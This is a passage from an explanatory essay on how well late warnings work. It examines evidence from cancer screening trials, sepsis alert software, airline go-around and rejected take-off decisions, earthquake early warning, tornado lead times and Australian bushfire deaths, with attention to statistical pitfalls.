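The National Lung Screening Trial later tested low-dose CT, which builds a detailed picture from many X-rays. American researchers randomly assigned about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to three yearly rounds of either CT scans or ordinary chest X-rays. In 2011 they reported 20% fewer deaths from lung cancer in the CT group. The early failures had therefore shown only that particular tests, used in a particular way, didn't save lives, not that lung cancer passes its critical point before any test can find it.

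The size of the fall in late-stage disease seems to matter a good deal. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis of breast cancer trials that found no reduction in deaths where late-stage disease fell by less than 10%, and an average reduction of 28% where it fell by 20% or more. *Heuriskance* reports falls of at least 20% in many successful programmes, including lung screening with low-dose CT. In the ovarian trial, late-stage cancers fell by about 10% in the blood-test group and not at all in the ultrasound group.

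Counting late-stage cancers instead of deaths would save years, but it can mislead. In the ovarian trial, stage IV cancers fell by almost a quarter, and anyone who had looked only at that figure might have recommended a national programme.

### Sepsis alerts

On a hospital ward, a warning may be useful for only a matter of hours. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites studies that associate each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in deaths. Many hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when the risk looks high. These alerts often come after the illness has begun, and sometimes after the staff have noticed it.

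*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used. The study examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, and patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of them. The model gave each patient a new score every 20 minutes and triggered an alert if the score was six or more out of 100.

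The researchers measured accuracy in the usual way, as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher top score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. They then repeated the calculation, leaving out more of the late predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | Accuracy | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
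|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff had ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, alerts that came before the staff had done anything were right 5% of the time. Since 4.9% of all the patients developed sepsis, these alerts gave the staff almost no information about any particular patient.

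The model's inputs included antibiotics, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis probably came from doctors who already suspected it. But Kamran and colleagues built a simpler model that left out doctors' orders, and its accuracy also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so part of the problem is that less information is available early in a stay.

The last row is also a strict test, because a doctor who orders a blood culture suspects sepsis but hasn't treated it yet, and an alert at that point might still speed up treatment. When the researchers counted predictions up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, accuracy was 0.55, slightly better than chance.

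### When the staff are already acting

In 85% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. A model that aims to predict the moment when patients meet the criteria may therefore be aiming too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. A model that predicted this moment four hours ahead would sound early, but its warning would come three hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. (They may have been quicker on paper than on a busy ward, since they were reading about patients somebody had picked out.)

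An alert has no value for a patient if the staff would do the same thing at the same time without it. It may even do harm, because people who get many useless alerts tend to start ignoring them. An alert has the best chance of helping in the other 15% of cases, in which the patient met the criteria before staff had ordered anything. An average over all patients is a poor measure of how well a model finds those cases.

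Epic released a second version of its model in November 2022, and results so far are mixed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 stays in four American health systems. It reports accuracy between 0.82 and 0.92, but also large differences between institutions, many false alarms and a heavy burden of alerts.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much such figures depend on the method. Using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, they found an accuracy of 0.86 over 31,951 stays, but judging every prediction separately gave 0.62. The highest score shows whether the model would have triggered an alarm at any point during a stay, but a nurse has to decide what to do about each score as it arrives, without knowing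 whether a higher one will follow. Even the higher figure includes predictions up to the onset of sepsis, by which time many doctors would already be treating it.

### A trial of the alert itself

An alert's accuracy doesn't show whether it helps patients live longer, because an accurate alert may change nothing and a crude one may prompt a doctor to look at the patient again. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025) note in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* that international guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis, although its effect on deaths has been uncertain.

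*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert, in random order. The alert first ran silently on all the wards, and about every two months the researchers made it visible to staff on five more. It went off when a patient showed at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state. Patients with these signs are already seriously ill, so this was a late warning.

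Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was visible, and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) when it was silent. The visible alert was associated with a lower risk of death only after the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and between periods. The adjusted risk was 15% lower, with a margin of error from 7% to 23%.

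An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose the risk of death without an alert is 2% in an early period and 4% in a later one, perhaps because of an epidemic, and the alert cuts that risk by a fifth in both periods. In the early period, 2,000 patients are on silent wards and 1,000 are on alert wards. In the later period, 1,000 are on silent wards and 2,000 are on alert wards.

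| | Silent wards | Alert wards |
|---|---|---|
| Early period | 40 deaths among 2,000 | 16 deaths among 1,000 |
| Later period | 40 deaths among 1,000 | 64 deaths among 2,000 |
| Total | 80 deaths among 3,000 | 80 deaths among 3,000 |

The totals are equal because more of the alert patients arrived when everyone's risk was higher. The real trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through much of the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of the patients on alert wards had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2% on silent wards. The analysis therefore had to adjust for the pandemic, and the finding depends on how well a statistical model separated the alert's effect from the pandemic's.

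The alert changed what staff did. Among patients who triggered it, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when it was visible and 6.8% when it was silent, a difference of about 330 patients. If the adjusted estimate is right, the alert prevented one death for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths. That is a large effect for such a modest change in treatment. The alert may also have led staff to start antibiotics sooner or watch patients more closely, or the estimate may be too high.

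The alerts may also have caused harm. After adjustment, patients on alert wards were more likely to need the emergency resuscitation team, start dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. The trial is the best evidence that an alert can save lives after an illness has started, but it would be much more convincing if a second trial, outside a pandemic, found the same benefit.

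### The average and the patient

Nobody can observe the same patient both with a warning and without it, so trials compare groups. Random allocation makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in everything except the warning. If people choose whether to have a test, the groups are not alike, because volunteers differ from everyone else even when they don't get the test. In the ovarian trial, 77% of the unscreened volunteers who developed cancer were alive a year after diagnosis, compared with 68% of similar patients nationally.

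A trial measures an average effect. If 100 of 1,000 unscreened people die and 80 of 1,000 screened people do, the screening probably prevented about 20 deaths, but nobody can tell which 20 of the 920 survivors would have died without it. If equal numbers die in both groups, the test may have helped nobody, or it may have saved ten people and led to needless operations that killed ten others.

A trial also cannot show when a particular patient passed the critical point. Knox faced this difficulty with cervical cancer, since nobody knew exactly how the disease had developed in the women who died of it. He therefore planned for a range of possible intervals between when a test could detect a cancer and when it became incurable. A health service can choose a testing schedule this way because the schedule only has to be right for enough patients, not for every one.

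The woman whose scan found a tumour at 60 can learn from her doctor how similar patients have done on average, but not whether her own critical point has passed. The doctor will usually recommend treatment in case it hasn't. If she is still alive at 80, neither of them will know whether the scan saved her or whether treatment at 63 would have worked just as well.

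## Checking a decision already under way, in experiments and flight records

In the screening trials, doctors hadn't begun treatment when the test result arrived. A warning can also reach people who have already committed to a course of action, such as a manager halfway through a project or a crew about to land. It can help them only if they would stop when stopping is the better choice. Psychologists have studied whether people do so with imaginary investments, and flight records show what airline crews do in real landings.

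### More money for a failing project

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students role-play a business investment decision. He varied whether they were personally responsible for an earlier decision and whether that decision had turned out well or badly. Staw argued that bad results can make people commit more, especially if they made the original decision, although most people would expect an investor to pull back. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

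Carrying on is sometimes the best choice, though. An investor may have little left to spend, just as the town had little of its evacuation left to finish. Persistence is irrational only if a newcomer facing the same remaining costs and prospects would be right to stop, so it helps to compare people who made the first decision with people who didn't. A company's records may show that it kept paying for a losing project, but not whether a newcomer would have done the same.

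Attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed success. The newest, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a mixed result from 2022 and a failure from 2021. The failed replication, Białek and colleagues' *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants. They put more money into the more promising projects, as a sensible investor would.

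Pooled results look stronger. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments on sunk costs, the money people have already spent and can't recover. It found a large effect, and an even larger one for information technology projects. Those experiments varied how much people had spent, whereas Staw varied who was responsible, so one effect could be reliable even if the other is weak. A pooled average can also be too high if researchers didn't publish experiments that found no effect. Responsibility and past spending are only two of the many proposed causes that *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed after more than 35 years of research.

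Past spending probably makes some people carry on too long, but the evidence that responsibility has the same effect is weaker. We can't infer much from either result about how a trained professional will respond to an alarm when lives are at stake.

### Landing from an unstable approach

Before landing, an airliner's crew must bring it to the right speed, rate of descent and flight path, with the wheels down and flaps set, by a height fixed in advance. This is commonly 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If they haven't done so by then, the approach is unstable, and most airlines' rules require a go-around, in which the crew stop descending, climb away and try again.

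Crews rarely follow this rule. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, state that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95% to 97% of those cases. In 10,000 approaches, 350 to 400 would be unstable, and only about 10 to 20 of those would end in a go-around. A couple of airlines privately reported compliance close to 100%, so low compliance isn't inevitable.

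*Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), published by the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that unstable approaches contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. If 4% of approaches were unstable, an unstable approach was about eight times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident. Some of that difference may be due to the weather, since gusty wind can both make an approach unstable and make the landing harder.

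The risk on any one such landing is still tiny. IATA's breakdown lists 37 accidents in those five years in which a crew continued to land after an unstable approach, including 14 in which the aircraft left the runway or taxiway and 13 hard landings. If airlines made 30 million landings a year, 4% of the approaches were unstable and crews continued 96% of those, then crews continued nearly 6 million unstable approaches over the five years, and about one in 150,000 ended in such an accident. The true rate would be higher if IATA's database missed some accidents.

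A pilot who makes 400 landings a year for 30 years would have 480 unstable approaches at that rate. If she continued every one, her chance of such an accident over her career would be about 0.3%. She would almost certainly conclude from experience that continuing is safe, even though the same habit contributes to several accidents a year across the industry.

A Flight Safety Foundation task force examined 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. In 42% of them, crews showed "press-on-itis", continuing an approach despite signs that they should abandon it. Crews went around in only 17%. Pilots also call press-on-itis plan continuation error. An alert described by the Foundation attributes it to an unconscious bias towards the original plan after conditions have changed. But the 76 cases include only flights that went wrong, so they can't show how often pressing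 on does no harm.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply 65%, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, by 83%, the share of those that a go-around would have avoided. But in their summary, the 83% refers only to aircraft that ran off the runway. The estimate also leaves out accidents that the extra go-arounds would cause.

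### Why pilots continue

To find out what crews were thinking, the Presage Group, a research company, surveyed 2,340 pilots for the project. Some had both gone around and continued an unstable approach in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe either their last go-around or the last unstable approach they had continued.

| Average answer | Went around | Continued |
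|---|---|---|
| The situation was risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| We should not have made that decision (1 to 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| My experience influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| Pressure from other pilots influenced it (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Company pressure to land influenced it (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |

Most pilots who continued an unstable approach thought at the time that they could manage, and many regretted it later. They gave company pressure very little weight. Fewer than half of all the pilots said that their company reprimanded people for flying unstable approaches. Pilots who continued were also less likely to consider their company's criteria realistic. In a separate exercise about imaginary flights, pilots said that they should be on the right path by about 800 feet but could correct their speed and rate of descent as late as about 500 feet.

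The survey can't show that a poor sense of danger made pilots continue an approach. It randomised which event pilots described, not what they did during it, and the two sets of events differed. Pilots who went around were more likely to report wind shear, a contaminated runway or too little visibility, so they may have felt more at risk because conditions were more dangerous. The random assignment also seems to have gone wrong. The go-around group made up 16% of the sample and the other group 36%, and 27% of the go-around group were based in Asia, compared with 14% of the other group.

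Many crews never seriously considered a go-around. Of the pilots in the table who continued, only 46% said they had discussed one. Across the whole survey, 56% of those describing a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who had continued. Part of that gap is to be expected, because a crew that goes around usually includes somebody who suggested it. But pilots who continued also felt more inhibited about calling for a go-around because of who was in charge in the cockpit.

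Continuing may sometimes be the safer choice. Crews report a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits, in about one go-around in ten. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, a presentation on the airline's new rules, describes the go-around as the most fatal phase of flight, by a factor of about 50 after adjustment. If 400 of 10,000 approaches are unstable and crews go around from 3% of those, they make 12 go-arounds, about one of them potentially hazardous. If every crew obeyed the rule and went around from all 400, about 40 go-arounds would be potentially hazardous, assuming the extra ones were no safer. Blajev and Curtis accept that crews should go around only when landing would be riskier, and they worry that existing guidance requires go-arounds from some very low-risk approaches.

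### The take-off decision speed

On take-off, crews face a limit of a different kind. Past a certain speed, they can no longer count on stopping before the end of the runway, so airlines settle beforehand when a warning should make them stop. The limit is a speed called V1, and the procedure usually runs as follows:

1. Before departure, the crew work out V1 for the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. It has to be low enough for the aircraft to stop on the runway and high enough for it to take off safely if an engine fails.
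2. At low speed, typically up to 80 or 100 knots, they stop for any failure or warning.
3. Between that speed and V1, they stop only for an engine failure or something that affects safe handling. Most modern aircraft hold back less important warnings during this stage.
4. As the aircraft reaches V1, the pilot who isn't flying, or an automatic voice, calls it out. If the pilot flying hasn't started to stop by then, the take-off goes ahead unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly.

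If an engine fails after V1, the crew continue the takeoff, but they still need the warning to control the aircraft, climb on the remaining power and decide where to land.

Code7700's *V1*, a page on a pilots' reference site, defines V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop. The decision therefore has to come earlier, though V1 is easy to misread as the moment to decide. American rules allow for some delay by adding the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds at V1, which is about 145 metres at 141 knots.

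Pilots may need more than two seconds to respond to an engine failure during takeoff. In *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, van Es (2010) describes a 1970 Qantas simulator study in which an engine failed without warning just before V1. In 14% of cases, at least two seconds passed before anyone called out the failure, and in 35% the pilot took at least two seconds to react to the call. An aircraft gains 3 to 6 knots every second, so a three-second delay adds 9 to 18 knots. In a later experiment at Cranfield, experienced airline pilots reacted faster as speed increased, but slowed again near V1, when they had the least time to spare.

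### Stopping too late

Van Es collected 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft didn't stop on the runway. Crews had decided to stop before V1 in only 17% of the cases up to 1993 and 11% of those afterwards.

In one case, at Frankfurt in March 1993, a Boeing 747 was almost fast enough to lift its nose when a loud bang sounded and the aircraft swung to the left. A buzzard had gone into one engine, so the warning was real, but the captain couldn't tell from it whether the aircraft could still fly. He had seen two buzzards over the runway and believed that two engines were damaged, so he took control and decided to stop. By then the aircraft had reached 177 knots, which was above V1, and there wasn't enough runway left. He steered onto soft ground to avoid hitting the landing-system equipment beyond the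 end.

Late stops that end safely are less likely to count as accidents or serious incidents, so the 90% is not the chance of running off the runway after a late stop. The Dutch Safety Board's *Rejected takeoff after the takeoff decision speed 'V1'* describes a Boeing 737 at Eindhoven in 2010 that stopped from above V1 with 500 metres to spare and no injuries. A late stop can also be the right decision. Van Es gives the example of an aircraft that can't lift its nose, and OPSGROUP's *Go/No Go*, an article for flight crews, cites a 2017 MD-83 accident as a case where the crew were right to stop.

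Many of the decisions were wrong, though, at least in hindsight. Van Es concluded that the crew should have continued in 51% of the cases up to 1993, when the industry released a training package on the subject, and in 44% of later cases. Without the cases he couldn't judge, the figures are 60% and 58%, so the quality of the decisions hardly changed. The rate of these accidents and incidents fell by 25%, but better engines, better tyres and the suppression of minor warnings may explain that.

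Here crews made the opposite mistake from the pilots who landed from unstable approaches, because they abandoned a take-off they should have continued. This mistake is rare, since crews reject only about one take-off in 1,800, and almost 90% of those stops happen below 100 knots. But the V1 rule is easier to follow than the one about unstable approaches, because pilots follow it by continuing what they are already doing.

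### Making a late check usable

A limit set in advance saves people from working out the point of no return while they are approaching it. The landing records show that a limit isn't enough if the people who must follow it think it is wrong. In the exercise about imaginary flights, the Presage Group randomly varied the wind, runway length and braking conditions, and found that poor braking made a particularly large difference to when pilots would go around. Blajev and Curtis therefore suggest letting some limits vary with conditions, as long as the crew agree on them before descending. A crew that must normally touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway might allow ten on a long, dry one. This is still a proposal, and the exercise tested what pilots said they would do, not whether they would obey a more flexible rule.

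It also helps to settle who can call a stop. Boeing tested this for take-offs in a 737 simulator and found that the aircraft stopped with the least runway to spare when the first officer both called the stop and carried it out. Many airlines now reserve the decision for the captain. Van Es points out that the original evidence was thin, because only six trials tested that arrangement and an experienced captain played the first officer. Boeing later tested a large group of airline crews, with real first officers, and became more confident in the result. During an approach there is usually more time, and giving only one person the right to speak up could make it harder for a junior pilot to prompt a go-around.

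Blajev and Curtis recommend requiring certain calls on every approach. If pilots speak only when something is wrong, silence may mean that all is well, that nobody noticed the problem or that somebody was afraid to mention it. If they must always make the call, a missing call shows that something is wrong. Blajev and Curtis also recommend automatic alerts that repeat until the crew correct the problem, and think these might do more than any other measure to improve decisions. They base this view on their account of pilots' psychology and on experience with systems that warn of high ground, not on a trial comparing crews with and without the new alerts.

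Another idea, from research on investments, is to make people answer for how they reach a decision, but the evidence for it has weakened. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt in 2021 to repeat earlier findings on accountability, first by following the original study as closely as possible and then with a stronger version.

Pilots also need to practise rejecting a take-off, because they rarely have to do it in earnest. Van Es estimates that a long-haul pilot may reject a take-off once in 25 years. Simulator rehearsal is standard, but comparing accidents before and after 1993 doesn't isolate its effect, partly because some airlines adopted only parts of the training package. What pilots rehearse may matter too, since simulator sessions often present a rejected take-off as a response to engine trouble, whereas 82% of the late stops after 1993 had other causes. Pilots who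 have practised only engine failures may never have learned that they can usually continue the take-off after a tyre bursts.

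## Records of earthquake, tornado, fire and flood warnings

People threatened by an earthquake, tornado, fire or flood usually depend on a public alert that has to reach them wherever they are, whereas a flight crew gets its warnings in the cockpit and rehearses for them in a simulator. Records of public alerts show how long people had to act and sometimes what they did. Because disaster warnings aren't issued at random, these records are weaker evidence of how many lives the alerts saved than a randomised trial would be.

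### Earthquake alerts and the blind zone

Seismologists can't predict earthquakes, so an earthquake warning always comes after the earthquake has started. The fastest waves from the fault, called P-waves, usually do little damage. The S-waves that follow carry most of the strong shaking and travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Sensors near the fault pick up the P-waves, computers estimate the earthquake's size, and an alert goes out by radio or internet, travelling far faster than either kind of wave.

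If an alert reaches phones 8 seconds after the fault starts to slip, the S-waves have already travelled 28 km, and everyone within that distance is being shaken before the alert arrives. This area is called the blind zone, and it usually includes the places with the worst damage. Someone 50 km away gets about 6 seconds of warning, and someone 100 km away gets about 21.

The United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2020) estimates that the blind zone has a radius of about 25 km for a system that delivers alerts as fast as Japan's. It adds that people take about 5 seconds on average to react. S-waves travel another 17.5 km in that time. By the earlier test, which compares lead time with response time, people within about 42 km therefore can't respond in time, and this area is nearly three times as large as the blind zone.

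These figures come from *Practical limitations of Earthquake Early Warning* (2020), in which the seismologist David Wald objected to how people promote such systems. News reports had promised Californians up to a minute of warning. Wald replied that almost all of the state's deadly earthquakes have started inland, close to the people they killed. In the 1994 Northridge earthquake, which killed several dozen people, a modern system would have given the worst-hit areas a late warning or none. California's system was already running when an earthquake struck Ridgecrest in 2019, but the most damaged area got no warning. Short warnings also limit automatic responses, since a commuter train in the San Francisco Bay Area takes about 10 seconds to slow from 70 to 40 miles an hour. Wald still considers the alerts a useful addition to other precautions, provided that officials are open about their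 limits.

### Acting on weak shaking

Faster computers would shrink the blind zone but couldn't remove it. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how much warning a perfect system with no delays could give. They assumed that a large earthquake begins just like a small one, so that nobody can know it will be large until much of the fault has broken.

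Strong shaking far from the fault requires a large earthquake, and a large earthquake takes time to grow. To warn someone 65 km away of shaking at 10% of the acceleration of gravity (10%g), the system would have to wait about 18 seconds to detect that a magnitude 8 earthquake was developing. The S-waves cover 65 km in 18.6 seconds, so the person would get about half a second of warning.

Minson and colleagues then considered a case that favours the system, a magnitude 8 rupture that begins off the coast of northern California and runs down the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco. They calculated how much warning the city would get for four levels of shaking, from light (2%g) to very strong (20%g).

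| Expected shaking that triggers the alert | Alert goes out, after the rupture starts | Warning before that shaking arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2%g | 20 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 5%g | 38 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 10%g | 54 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 20%g | 67 seconds | 8 seconds |

The very strong shaking arrives at about 75 seconds, the sum of the figures in the last row. Someone who takes cover at the first alert, when the system forecasts only light shaking, has about 55 seconds before the dangerous shaking arrives, while someone who waits for an alert of dangerous shaking has 8. Minson and colleagues therefore conclude that early warning most helps people who act at low thresholds and need little time to act.

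This produces many unnecessary alerts, because most earthquakes that look threatening at 20 seconds stop growing. Whether they are worth accepting depends on how much loss the response itself causes. Suppose one alert in 50 is followed by dangerous shaking, and acting on that alert prevents a loss of 100 units. A school that loses 1 unit each time it takes cover would lose 50 units for every 100 it saves, so it should act on every alert. A surgeon who loses 10 units each time an operation stops would lose 500 for every 100 saved, and should wait for a more definite alert. In Nadin's article on the debate, *How good is earthquake early warning?*, a USGS scientist draws the same distinction between schools and operating theatres.

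A low threshold also helps because two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a place very differently, depending partly on the ground. Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy*, found that even when an earthquake's size and location are known exactly, people with a fixed damage threshold should expect more missed alerts than false ones. They advise anyone who can tolerate false alarms to ask for alerts at shaking far below the level that causes damage.

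### Tests on real earthquakes

*How often can Earthquake Early Warning systems alert sites* (Meier, Kodera and colleagues, 2020) tested three warning methods on recordings of 219 Japanese earthquakes. In shallow earthquakes on land, about half of the sites with moderate to strong shaking would have had more than 5 seconds of warning, and fewer than 20% of those with severe to extreme shaking would have had any warning. The results were much better for very large offshore earthquakes, in which many of the worst-shaken sites would have received an alert in time.

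So Wald is right about the typical deadly earthquake in California, but the blind zone doesn't contain everyone in danger, as his critics say. Meier adds in Nadin's article that strong shaking can take some time to build up after people first feel the ground move, so an alert that arrives during the shaking may still come before the worst of it. A worker on a building site might need only a second or two to step away from something that could fall.

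Earthquake warning systems perform somewhat worse in use than calculations predict. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024 set off about five million phone alerts. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, estimate that the longest possible warning before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on the place. But alerts take time to travel from the warning centre to phones. Saunders and Wald (2025), in *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, compared six California earthquakes with what people reported afterwards, and found more short, late and missing warnings than the alerts' publication times would suggest.

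People also have to use the seconds they get. *The December 5, 2024 Offshore Cape Mendocino Earthquake* (Goltz, 2025) reports preliminary survey results showing that people alerted before the shaking were far less likely to do nothing than other people. Many of the people who got this early alert braced themselves mentally or moved away from hazards, but only 6.9% of the group dropped to the floor, took cover and held on, the response officials recommend.

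### Phone alerts before, during and after the shaking

The largest set of survey answers comes from Google, which uses Android phones both to detect earthquakes and to warn people. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen, Barski and colleagues, 2025) covers three years of alerts around the world. Of the people who answered a survey, 36% had received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it.

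When a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck near Istanbul in April 2025, phones detected it 5.3 seconds after it began, and more than 16 million users received an alert. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, calculate that people who received a timely warning had a median of 56 seconds. But that figure is for weak shaking, and the people with the longest warnings were mostly far from the epicentre. Istanbul, 75 km from the epicentre, had about 5 seconds of warning.

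The system did much worse with its more urgent message. It sends a quiet "Be Aware" notification where it predicts weak shaking and a loud "Take Action" alert, which overrides a phone's silent mode, where it predicts moderate shaking or more. It slightly underestimated this earthquake, so almost none of the roughly 8 million people who experienced moderate shaking or worse could have received the loud alert. For the few who could, it came 7 to 18 seconds too late. Most had already received the quiet one. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that if the earthquake had struck at night, the quiet notification would not have woken most people.

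Of the 67,056 people who answered the survey question about timing, 50.5% received the alert before the shaking, 26.9% during it and 22.6% after it. Within 50 km of the epicentre, most respondents received it during or after the shaking.

Among people alerted after the shaking, 8,498 still called the alert "extremely helpful". That is about 56% of the late group, compared with 69% of those alerted beforehand, if everyone who answered the question about timing also rated the alert. People in the late group were more likely to say the alert was no help at all (about 8%, against 0.5%) and that they would trust the next one less.

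This kind of rating doesn't show that the alert protected anyone. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that 79% of people who received an alert but felt no shaking also found it very helpful. A late alert can still help with later decisions by telling people that what they felt was an earthquake, how large it was and what to do if there are aftershocks. People may also value the warning for its own sake. *How Did People React to the Early Warning* (2025) found that users in the much larger Turkish earthquake of 2023 appreciated not being taken by surprise, even if they did nothing to make themselves safer.

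Opinions of late alerts were less favourable on the social network X. Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, used a language model to classify 511 posts about the Istanbul earthquake, and found that people who wrote about late alerts overwhelmingly considered them unhelpful. Many also described them as inaccurate, even when the information was correct. People who post about an alert are probably not typical of those who receive one, and some of the posts classed as late came from people who never got an alert. But people who rate an alert also choose to respond, so the gap between the two results shows how much the findings depend on who responds.

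Google employees wrote most of these studies, and the system has had serious failures. Android Authority reports that Google admitted limitations in its detection algorithms during the 2023 earthquakes. The newest evidence is more encouraging. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the system, says that after two earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, people posted videos of phones sounding 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking started. The videos show that some people had time to act, but not how many others, closer to the fault, had none. People whose alerts came late also had less reason to film them.

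### Tornadoes and the fifteen-minute mark

Tornado warnings give people minutes rather than seconds, and most people need only a few minutes to reach a basement or an inner room. The first few minutes of warning should therefore help a great deal, and additional minutes less.

In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2008) studied how warning lead times affected casualties from tornadoes in the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2002. Warnings clearly reduced injuries, by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths also fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but tornadoes with longer lead times seemed to kill more people than tornadoes with no warning.

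According to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, people died in only about 300 of the 18,000 tornadoes. When researchers divide those 300 by length of warning, a few very deadly storms can determine the result for a whole group. The findings therefore don't justify holding back a warning until 15 minutes are left.

The storms in each group also differ. Brotzge (2013) found that tornadoes from stronger storms are easier to warn about, and that supercells, which are large rotating storms, caused 97% of tornado deaths. Suppose a long warning cuts the average number of deaths in a violent tornado from 5 to 4, and weaker tornadoes kill nobody. If 10 of 100 tornadoes with short warnings are violent, they kill 50 people. If 30 of 100 tornadoes with long warnings are violent, they kill 120. The tornadoes with long warnings kill more than twice as many people, even though the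 longer warnings save 30 lives.

Researchers can adjust for a tornado's strength, but official ratings rely largely on the damage it did, which also depends on what it hit. Researchers also can't fully adjust for the width of its path, its speed or the number of people at home. A longer warning may itself put some people in danger. Given half an hour, they might drive away and meet the tornado on the road, or decide that the danger has passed and come out of the basement. Researchers can't separate this effect from differences between storms using only records of deaths and lead times.

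Earlier warnings can also be less accurate, because forecasters have less evidence when they issue them. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which extends the records to 2004, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The effect was about as large as that of lead time, so the National Weather Service probably couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to warn people earlier. The earthquake advice is different because users of those alerts choose their own threshold and know that most alerts will come to nothing, while households don't choose when tornado sirens sound and may start to ignore them.

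### Black Saturday and leaving late

The best response to a tornado is much the same even with a longer warning, but for a wildfire it can reverse as time runs out.

On 7 February 2009, now known as Black Saturday, bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria killed 173 people and destroyed more than 2,000 homes. The official advice at the time was to prepare a property and stay to defend it, or to leave early. Its main purpose was to stop people from leaving at the last minute, when smoke, fallen trees and other cars can trap them on the road. A car protects people from the heat of a fire much less than a house does. Haynes and colleagues (2010) studied 552 civilian deaths in Australian bushfires between 1900 and 2008 and found that late evacuation was the most common circumstance, accounting for about a third of the deaths.

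Most of those who died on Black Saturday, however, were in houses rather than on the road. The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission, which investigated the disaster, counted 113 deaths inside houses and 11 in vehicles. In a review for the commission, Handmer, O'Neil and Killalea (2010) classed about 69% of those who died as sheltering passively and about 14% as fleeing.

These counts don't show that driving away late was safer, because many more people were in houses than on the roads. In an invented example, 5,000 people stay in their houses and 100 die, while 200 drive away as the fire arrives and 20 die. Five times as many people die in houses, but the risk of death is 2% in a house and 10% on the road. Nobody knows how many people were in each place, so the deaths alone can't show which choice was safer.

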